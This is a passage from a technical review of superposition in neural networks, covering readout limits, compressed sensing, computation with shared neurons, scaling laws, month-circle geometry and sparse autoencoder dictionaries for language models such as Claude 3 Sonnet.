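Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect of the readout with an opposite pair like the one in the two-feature network, except that each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, which leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout leaves half the variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Its estimate of feature 1 rises by 1/2 when feature 1 appears and falls by 1/2 when feature 2 appears. A larger weight would reduce the error when feature 1 appears but increase it when feature 2 does. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly.

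The gap can be much wider with more features. For n uncorrelated features with equal variance in d dimensions, any linear readout leaves at least (n − d)/n of the total variance unexplained. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, at least 96% is unexplained. Yet a threshold of one half worked well in the earlier example of such a layer, where 20 active features typically caused interference of only about 0.07.

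A feature that is active on one input in 5,000 has a variance of about 0.0002, while the squared interference is about 0.005, roughly 24 times as large. The raw readout therefore has a larger average squared error than always guessing the feature's mean. A threshold removes nearly all of this error because it discards small readings.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides a more powerful readout. Of all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the activation vector, it picks the one whose strengths have the smallest total size. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation vector is (1, 1). Dot products give readings of 1, 1 and 1.41, as though all three features were active. The vector could have come from the first two features at strength 1, a total of 2, or from the third alone at 1.41. Compressed sensing picks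 the third alone, which is right if only one feature was active.

The main result, from 2006, is that with suitable directions, compressed sensing can exactly recover every combination of up to k active features out of n, using a width of order k·log(n/k) (cited by Garg and colleagues). For 20 active features out of 100,000, that width is about 170 times a constant. However, compressed sensing has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer can't do. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can carry out step-by-step versions of it. Language models might therefore pack features more densely than a linear readout could reveal, but whether they do is unknown.

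### Why a linear readout needs so much width

Suppose one fixed linear readout must recover each of n features to within an error e, for every combination of up to k active features. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k²·log n is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary when n is much larger than k³. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the required width, whereas with compressed sensing the required width roughly doubles.

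The proof allows the probe vector that reads out a feature to differ from that feature's direction. The dot product of feature i's probe with feature j's direction measures how much j disturbs the readout of i. In an n-by-n table of these dot products, the diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others should be small.

Because all the vectors have d entries, the table has at most d independent rows. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere needs many independent rows. So if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must exceed e/k. A single entry of that size does little harm, since the readout can tolerate a total error of e.

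Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. They then represent each feature as a point and draw a line between any two that interfere. By Turán's theorem, if every large group of points contains a line, there must be many lines overall. Here there are enough lines that some feature's probe picks up at least 2k other features, and at least k of those push its readout in the same direction. On an input where exactly those k features are active at full strength, the error is more than k × e/k = e, so the readout fails.

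Features with nearly identical directions can still be read separately, so showing that too many directions in too few dimensions must nearly coincide doesn't limit how many features can be read back. For example, the feature directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) can be read with the probes (0.5, 5) and (0.5, −5). Each probe gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. But the probes are long, so they also magnify noise. Garg and colleagues construct a set of readable features whose directions all nearly coincide. They also prove that if all the feature vectors and probes have length close to one, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

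The quadratic requirement still holds if the readout adds an offset and a ReLU. For features that are either 0 or 1, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any readout that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum. If an input without the feature has a larger weighted sum than an input with it, an increasing function can't reverse their order.

### Typical combinations

Most of this width is needed for unlucky combinations of features. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a feature's readout would shift by about 1.2 if the twenty features that overlap most with it were all active, compared with a typical shift of 0.07. A shift of 1.2 is enough to make an absent feature look fully present. A guarantee for every combination has to include those twenty features, even if no text ever activates them together.

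Vompa proved a weaker guarantee, published in September 2026, that needs much less width. It fixes one set of k active features, draws all the directions at random and allows a small probability of failure q. If there is no other noise, a linear readout that uses the feature directions themselves has every error below e as long as

d ≥ (2k/e²)·ln(2n/q)

The width now grows in proportion to k. For 20 active features out of 100,000, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the width is about 2,700 dimensions. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, and a refined version of the calculation closely matched the simulated failure rate when failures were rare.

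This is probably closer to what a language model needs, since the model has to handle the text it actually receives and can tolerate occasional mistakes. But the proof assumes that directions are spread uniformly at random and are independent of which features are active together. Nothing in training enforces either assumption, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

### Computing with features in superposition

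A network has to compute with its features as well as read them back. Garg and colleagues point out that even if a layer stores exponentially many features, the next layer takes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. The next layer can't devote a neuron to each feature, so it has to compute new features using neurons that each serve several old ones.

In a 2022 example that Shi and colleagues review, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing each feature's output separately would take two neurons per feature. When features were sparse, a network with fewer neurons than features learned to share neurons among them. Because of this sharing, a feature could also raise an unrelated output. In one pattern the researchers traced, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU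 set it to zero.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024 that, for a family of logical tasks, computing many features takes much more width than storing them. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the network receives features that are on or off, with at most two on, and must output the logical AND of each pair on a given list, such as "is in French and is a question". A layer can store n such outputs in a width of order log n. But an architecture that can compute any such list, in any order, needs a different setting of its weights for each ordering. A million outputs have about 2 to the power of 18.5 million orderings, so the weights must hold at least 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that requires a square weight matrix about 1,500 wide.

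If an architecture must be able to compute any list of n features with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, it needs a width of at least order √(n·log n). Adler and Shavit constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with a width of order √n·log n. A layer of width d can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, but under this limit a network of that width can compute only about d²/log d features.

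A single fixed task can need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues, also in 2024, designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and an offset of −1, so it fires only when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both members of a pair gives the AND for that pair, with some error from other active features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. If each input has its own neuron, the width grows more slowly, as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that this power is 25 billion for a million features, so the result has little bearing on networks of practical size.

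Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random layers make the AND of every pair of features readable without any training. Finding "French and question" with a probe in a language model's layer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute that combination.

### Do trained networks learn to do this?

Three papers with the same senior author show how hard this is to establish. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. A residual connection also carried the input around the neurons to the output. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation.

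Bhagat and colleagues (2026) attributed the network's advantage to a slight change in the task. The residual connection and the fixed random input directions had added a small weighted mixture of the other features to the target, which was otherwise the ReLU of each feature. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, even when they started from a network already trained with it. Each of their curves comes from a single training run, and they did not fully explain how the network used the mixture, but the original loss comparison no longer supports the claim about computation.

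Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean task without the residual connection. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned to share its neurons. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. One error of 1 adds as much to the squared-error loss as two errors of 0.71, but it adds twice as much as they do to the fourth-power loss. The fourth power therefore favours small errors on every feature over large errors on half of them.

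The researchers tested whether the network computed with the shared neurons by moving one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons used for another feature. The largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is better evidence of shared computation than a low loss. It shows that training can find shared computation in a small network, and that whether it does can depend on the choice of loss.

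### Interference in the weights

Superposition also leaves spurious connections in a network's weights, called interference weights, like those between the pentagon's features. Olah and colleagues studied them in the ReLU output model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature should connect only to its own output. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The useful connections were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

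Most interference weights in that model are small, so discarding small weights would remove them. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that depend on mixtures of inputs, real and interference weights overlap in size. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, found a similar overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

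One way to identify the real weights is to remove each one and see whether the loss rises. A dictionary of ten million features has 10¹⁴ possible connections between two layers, too many to test individually. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a weight's size or its average effect, and these worked fairly well at keeping the weights that mattered most to the loss. They describe the results as preliminary and have low confidence in them. They are also unsure whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights, since the network does compute with them and attackers may be able to exploit them.

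### A prediction about larger models

Researchers can also test a prediction of superposition in language models without identifying every feature. As language models grow, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that overlap between features is one cause. Well-spread directions in a layer of width d have an average squared overlap of about 1/d. If interference from this overlap causes the error, and the loss grows with the square of the interference, then the part of the loss due to limited width should be proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width would halve it.

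In their toy model, this holds for a wide range of feature frequencies when the network stores all features with overlap. If frequencies fall off steeply enough, the exponent changes. If the network instead stores only the most frequent features, the loss depends on how common the dropped features are.

They then fitted the loss of four families of publicly released language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, and found that it fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the exponent was −0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the predicted −1, but miss it by about two error margins. An exponent of −0.91 means doubling the width removes 47% of this part of the loss instead of the predicted 50%.

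The evidence that overlap causes the loss is weaker. Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and measured the overlaps between token directions in the models' output layers. They called these data "quite noisy" and did not fit an exponent to them. Even clean data would not have shown that overlap causes the loss. When tokens far outnumber the d dimensions, the lower bound on overlap is close to 1/d, so any well-spread set of directions would have overlaps near that value whether or not interference limits the model's predictions.

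Depth is another difficulty, because wider models usually have more layers too. A follow-up paper, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), proposes that the loss contains one term proportional to 1/width, another proportional to 1/depth, and a third for training time. If width and depth grow in proportion, the first two terms have the same shape, and an exponent near −1 could come entirely from depth. Width and depth do grow in proportion in Farseer, one of the model families Liu and Gore examined, so its data can't separate the two effects. Their formula also fits Pythia and Chinchilla, but they fixed the exponents beforehand and fitted only the coefficients. These fits show that the theory is consistent with the data, but they don't measure the exponent for width.

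Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models with 152 combinations of width and depth, at twelve fixed parameter counts. They measured how strongly the output responded to changes in different parts of the input, and how much those responses overlapped. Among models of equal size, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the loss for models with 10 million to 50 million parameters, but a slightly negative correlation at 1 million and 1.6 million. The measure also increases when responses become stronger without overlapping more, so it can't isolate the effect of overlap.

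The more common explanation of scaling laws is based on how often different facts and skills appear in the data. If some are much more common than others, and larger models learn progressively rarer ones, the loss follows a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. This can also produce the observed exponent. If the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i², a model that stored the d most common features and dropped the rest would have a loss proportional to 1/d. Token frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as 1/i, so if the model dropped rare tokens in the same way, its loss would improve much more slowly with width. This favours the superposition explanation if tokens are the right features to count, but a language model represents much more than individual tokens.

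Training similar models on data with different feature frequencies would help distinguish between the explanations. Liu and Gore expect such changes to affect mainly the coefficients and leave the exponents the same, whereas the exponents should change if the data-based account is correct.

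## Words that occur together: when overlap between directions helps

The calculations so far treated features as independent, so knowing one was active gave no information about the others. In real text, though, a passage that contains "Christmas" is more likely than most to contain "December". When features occur together in regular patterns, overlap between their directions can make a readout more accurate, and training may then place related features close together instead of spreading them apart.

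### Features that coincide and features that exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues studied this in their 2022 toy network by linking features into sets. In a correlated set, one random draw made the features either all active or all inactive, though each active feature had its own strength. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

The networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was room. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

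Suppose the two features in the earlier network share one dimension, and are both active with probability p and both inactive otherwise. If they point in opposite directions, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected squared error is p/3. If they point in the same direction, with w1 = w2 = 1/√2, each output is the average of the two strengths, and the expected squared error is p/12, a quarter as much. If the features are never active together, opposite directions cause no error.

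In another experiment, a network represented six features, grouped into three correlated pairs, in a two-dimensional layer. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, the directions in each pair moved closer together until they merged, and the network did the same thing as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition works better as features become sparser, while principal component analysis works better as they become more correlated.

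In a larger network trained on two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. If the same is true of language models, the directions of features active in one kind of text may barely overlap, so principal component analysis could be reliable on that text even if it fails on text in general.

### An autoencoder for Wikipedia's vocabulary

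Linked sets only roughly resemble language, where thousands of words are correlated to different degrees, so Prieto and colleagues took their features from text. They split Wikipedia articles into stretches of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in each, leaving out common words such as prepositions. Each of the 1.6 million training examples is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. They trained the ReLU network of 2022 to pass each list through a narrower layer and rebuild it.

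In that network, the interference in the readout of feature i is the sum of (wi·wj)·xj over the other features. If the features are independent, this sum is only noise to be filtered out, but if they are correlated, it can carry information about whether feature i is present.

In the simplest case, two features always have the same strength x and share one dimension, with w1 = w2 = 1/√2. The readout of either feature is then x/2 from its own direction plus x/2 from the other's, for a total of x. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

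The same thing works for larger groups when their covariance has low rank. The covariance is a table of how each pair of features varies together, and its rank is the number of independent patterns needed to produce all that variation. If the rank is no greater than the number of dimensions, a linear network can keep every pattern and rebuild the features perfectly. With each feature measured from its average, the interference is then

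(1 − ‖wi‖²)·xi

which is always proportional to the correct value.

Suppose the twelve months rise and fall together in a text according to its time of year, so that month j departs from its average by cos(θ − 30°·j), where θ is the time of year as an angle. Two patterns, a cosine and a sine, are enough to describe all twelve departures. If the twelve directions are spaced around a circle at 30-degree intervals, each with a squared length of 1/6, the readout of each month is exactly right. One sixth of it comes from the month's own direction and five sixths from the other eleven.

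This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve directions add up to 2, the number of dimensions, whereas filtering out interference requires directions of length about one, whose squared lengths add up to about 12. Weight decay, the training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the circle. A tight bottleneck, a layer much narrower than the number of features, also favours it because there is too little room to keep the directions apart.

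The disadvantage appears when a text departs from the usual pattern. If the text mentions December and no other month, December's own direction adds only 1/6 to the readout for December. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so a network has to balance accuracy in typical contexts against accuracy in unusual ones.

### Circles, clusters and the Beatles

Prieto and colleagues first trained networks on artificial data in which twelve features had this kind of cyclic correlation. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are enough to give each of the six pairs its own. With twelve dimensions, every feature's direction was at right angles to the others.

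On the Wikipedia data, the month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions formed a circle in calendar order when plotted along their first two principal components. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the months' variation (R² = 0.98). If all 10,000 words had been uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear readout from 1,000 dimensions could have explained at most 10% of the total variation.

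The directions for seasonal words lay near those for the months they occur with. "Christmas" on its own produced a readout of only about 0.2, but "December" and "day" in the same stretch of text raised it towards 1. Interference improved the readout in 81% of the held-out examples containing "Christmas". When a text listed every month, the months' contributions nearly cancelled, so they did not produce a false readout for "Christmas".

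Rarer words depended even more on context. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in ordinary text, but near zero when each word was presented alone. Through constructive interference, the network inferred their presence in large part from the surrounding words. This could produce false readings of "Beatles" in any text about similar music, but the negative bias and ReLU suppressed many of them.

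A word's frequency strongly affected how it was represented. In one 800-dimensional network, a linear readout was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU to reach it. As the layer became wider, the directions for the months stopped forming a circle and became nearly perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals I to X stayed in an ordered arrangement.

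Words with related meanings, such as sports terms and proper names, also formed clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay brought them back at 800. Clustering is a poor guide to how well the network stores a word, because a network can place a word in the right subject area before it can distinguish that word from related ones. Words with an R² below 0.3 clustered too, and medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups in the 200-dimensional network even though it reconstructed many of their words badly.

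The results were similar on a second collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle, and in a two-layer transformer trained to output which words had appeared so far. Both setups are much simpler than a language model that predicts the next word, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each way of handling interference prevails.

### Circles that do not come from correlations

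A circle can also appear when no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, and another to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no number or city tended to accompany any other. The first network still arranged its numbers in circles, and the second arranged its cities in a map.

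The difference depends on whether the features are presence-coding or value-coding. In the Wikipedia network, "January" is a presence-coding feature, a yes-or-no property with its own direction, and the circle appears because twelve such directions share a small space. The addition and city networks have value-coding features, which are the sine and cosine of an angle in the first and two map coordinates in the second. Plotting the sine against the cosine gives a circle, and plotting the coordinates gives a map, even if the features' directions are perpendicular, so these shapes are not evidence of superposition.

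A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the representation to see what the networks relied on:

| What remained of the representation | City directions, accuracy | Modular addition, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

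The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, so these networks clearly did most of their work with them.

The month circle in the Wikipedia network fits the basic account of the linear representation hypothesis, since each month has one direction and the directions add. A cosine fits less well because scaling it changes its meaning, as with a year stored as a length. For example, doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle.

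Prieto and colleagues suggest classifying a circle found in a larger model by checking whether it matches the way its members occur together in the data. This test is weaker for language models, because neighbouring months tend to occur together and also have neighbouring values. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that a feature such as a city might have one part that encodes whether it is present and another that encodes its value.

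### Why the months form a circle

Co-occurrence can produce a circle, as in the Wikipedia network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape mathematically for word vectors. Each pair of words gets a score equal to the difference between how often they occur near each other and how often they would by chance, divided by the average of those two frequencies. Standard training methods for word vectors make the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equal to their score.

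The derivation assumes that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and March have the same score as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it holds closely in Wikipedia text.

We number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(k) for the score of two months k apart. Going k months forward or backward gives the same distance, so C(k) = C(−k). The scores form a 12-by-12 table whose entry for months i and j is C(i − j). Since the dot products between word vectors match this table, the principal components of the vectors are the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that multiplication by the table only rescales.

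Try a wave with n cycles per year, which has the value cos(2πnj/12) at month j. Multiplying it by the table gives, at month i,

sum over j of C(i − j)·cos(2πnj/12)

= sum over k of C(k)·cos(2πn(i − k)/12)

= cos(2πni/12)·[sum over k of C(k)·cos(2πnk/12)] + sin(2πni/12)·[sum over k of C(k)·sin(2πnk/12)]

The second line replaces j with i − k, and the third expands the cosine of a difference. The last bracket is zero because the sine changes sign between k and −k while C does not. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, the first bracket, which we can call λn. A sine wave with n cycles gives the same constant, so the components come in pairs. Month i has the coordinates

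√(λn/6)·(cos(2πni/12), sin(2πni/12))

on the nth pair. For n = 1, these are twelve points spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle.

The circle appears in the first two principal components only if λ1 is larger than the other constants, which depends on how C falls with distance. Suppose the score is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. Then λ1 = 1.98, λ2 = 0.98 and λ3 = 0.61, and the rest are smaller. The constant pattern, n = 0, is the same for every month, so subtracting the average removes it. The once-a-year pair then accounts for 44% of the variation among the months, and the twice-a-year pair for 22%. When C falls smoothly with distance, slow waves generally have the largest constants, and the faster waves add ripples that bend the circle out of its plane.

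A range of years has a start and an end, so it does not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for scores that fall exponentially with distance. The components are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range. One of the first two components mainly separates early years from late ones, and the other separates the middle years from both ends, so the years trace an open curve instead of a loop.

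These shapes appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The word "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded through the layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. The curve for years in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so much text about the wars that those years do not follow the general pattern.

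The circle does not depend on the months occurring near each other. When Karkada and colleagues replaced every score between two months with zero, the value expected by chance, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still placed the months in a circle. Other words provide the same information. For example, "ski" occurs with winter months and "beach" with summer ones. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Time of year affects so much of the vocabulary that changing the 144 scores between months, in a table of 25,000 by 25,000, has little effect on the table's main patterns.

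The proofs apply to word vectors, which are fixed for each word, and Karkada and colleagues have no comparable theory for activations that change with context. The arrangement of the months also depends on the training objective. An autoencoder with enough dimensions makes the months perpendicular because it is trained only to rebuild each word. Word vectors keep the months in a circle in any number of dimensions that can hold one, because they are trained to match the table of co-occurrences.

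### Perpendicular directions as a special case

We should therefore expect near-perpendicular directions when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. The estimate that 20 active features shift a readout by about 0.07 assumed that their overlaps had unrelated signs and partly cancelled. If the active features all concern one topic and overlap positively, their contributions add up instead. This helps when reading a feature from that topic that is present, but causes a false reading if the feature is absent.

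The cosine between two directions is an incomplete measure of interference. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiply it by how often the two features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Features that are never active together therefore score zero even if their cosine is 0.5, and a pair with a cosine of only 0.05 can still interfere considerably if both features are constantly active at the same time.

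They applied this measure to sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the autoencoders with the fewest constraints, the interactions between different dictionary directions, counting positive and negative ones alike, totaled 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed activation vector. Positive interactions exceeded negative ones by roughly 15–25% of that squared length. A positive interaction means that two contributions make the vector longer, not necessarily more accurate or more useful to the language model. The autoencoder learned these directions, and the language model's own features may differ from them.

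When separating a model's features, the reason for an overlap matters as well as its size. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related. A method that separates all the directions removes incidental interference but can also discard the relationships in structural interference. Prieto and colleagues' month circle complicates this division because it reflects real relationships and also saves space.

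### Whether the network uses the shape

If simple word counts are enough to produce a circle, finding one in a language model does not show that the model computes with it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods that analyse activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in them, rather than the features the model uses in its computations.

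Month arithmetic is a good test of whether a model calculates by rotating a circle, since rotation would be a natural way to count forward through the calendar. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model correctly answered 82% of questions with gaps of up to a year. The activation vectors at the starting month, "August" in this example, lay on a circle of months. But the model combined the starting month and the gap at the final word of the question, around layer 18, and a circle for the answer did not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

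When asked which month is six months after August, the model seems to add ordinary numbers. August is month 8, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant part of the activation vector from a month question into an unrelated addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different answers, although both stand for September and would be at the same point on a month circle. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February".

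This is strong evidence that the model does not add months by moving around the month circle, and the results for weekdays and hours were similar. The circle may still help the model identify August as month 8 before the addition, or turn 14 into February afterwards.

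## Feature dictionaries extracted from language models

Researchers knew the Wikipedia autoencoder's features because they had chosen the words. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers try to learn the feature directions from the model's activation vectors. They look for a dictionary, a large set of directions that can rebuild almost any activation vector by combining a few at a time. They usually call these directions features, although they disagree about whether the directions match the features the model itself uses.

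An accurate dictionary shows that sparse sums of directions can approximate the activations. Steering experiments can show that the directions affect the model's behaviour. But a different set of directions might do equally well on both tests, so neither result establishes that these directions are the units the network computes with.

### Words with several meanings

The idea is older than large language models. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word vectors, which give a word like "tie" a single vector even though it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They found that this vector is close to a weighted sum of one vector for each meaning, with more weight on the more common meanings. To check this, they took pairs of unrelated words and merged each pair into one invented word, whose vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. They then recovered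 meanings without labels by learning roughly 2,000 directions and writing each word's vector as a sum of at most five of them.

A word vector averages over every use of the word in training, so the vector for "tie" would mix the word's meanings even if each use had only one. An activation vector represents one word in one context, so if it is also a sparse sum, averaging over contexts can't explain why.

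### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from millions or billions of activation vectors. For each vector x, it first computes a strength for every entry:

fi = ReLU(ei·(x − b) + ci)

Here ei is a list of weights for entry i, ci is an offset, and b is a vector that stays the same for every input. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the entries with nonzero strength:

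x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

where each d is a direction of length one. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt vectors plus a penalty on total strength. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could rebuild every vector perfectly in countless ways. Training must also fix the length of each direction or include it in the penalty, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

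The autoencoder's penalty, like the one in compressed sensing, favours rebuilding a vector from one direction instead of two when the total strength is lower. But compressed sensing algorithms search for the best combination for each input, while the autoencoder computes the strength of each entry with only one weighted sum and a ReLU.

The penalty also makes strengths too low. If a single entry should have strength s, the loss for assigning it strength f is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest strengths (TopK) or by leaving a strength unchanged once it passes a learned threshold (JumpReLU).

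### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. Some entries responded to a single kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The researchers could check such an entry by measuring how much more likely that kind of text was when the entry was active.

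They had first tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. A polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss even without superposition. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token from four equally common features that never occur together, each with its own correct token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

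Bricken and colleagues also chose the autoencoder partly because it is a weak search method. A more powerful one might recover features that the network cannot access, whereas an autoencoder has much the same structure as one of the network's own layers. The researchers stayed neutral on whether networks are really made of such features or the features are a convenient description, but they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a quirk of one model.

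In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activation vectors from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 entries active per token on average. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

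| Entries in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to brain science, sarcasm or errors in code. Rarer concepts generally had their own entries only in larger dictionaries.

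The researchers wrote a description of each entry they judged and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate it against passages that activated the entry, from 0 for an irrelevant description to 3 for one that cleanly identified the text. This tests whether the concept is present when the entry is active. Some entries fail to activate on text that contains their concept, which the test does not detect.

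A convincing description of the examples that most strongly activate a direction is weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets. They also saw one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

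### The activation that dictionaries leave out

Up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer remained unexplained. Larger dictionaries reduce this share, but perhaps not to zero. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with n entries, the unexplained share is

0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

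That is 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for a million. It would approach 19% as the number of entries grows without limit, though that figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries they measured.

Some of the reconstruction error probably comes from features too rare for the dictionary to learn, and some comes from feature strengths that the penalty has reduced. Features that are active on most inputs add to the penalty each time, so the autoencoder may leave them out too. Curved representations are also hard to reconstruct because it takes many straight directions to cover a curve. Engels and colleagues could predict part of the error vector with a weighted sum of the original activations, so the error is not just random noise.

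The share of variance a dictionary explains is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it misses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, as Shi and colleagues describe. They built the first part from directions chosen for their effect on which words the model would produce, and it held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the matching part for another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the second part instead did so in 5% of trials. A dictionary could therefore explain most of the variance and miss much of what drives the model's behaviour, or the reverse.

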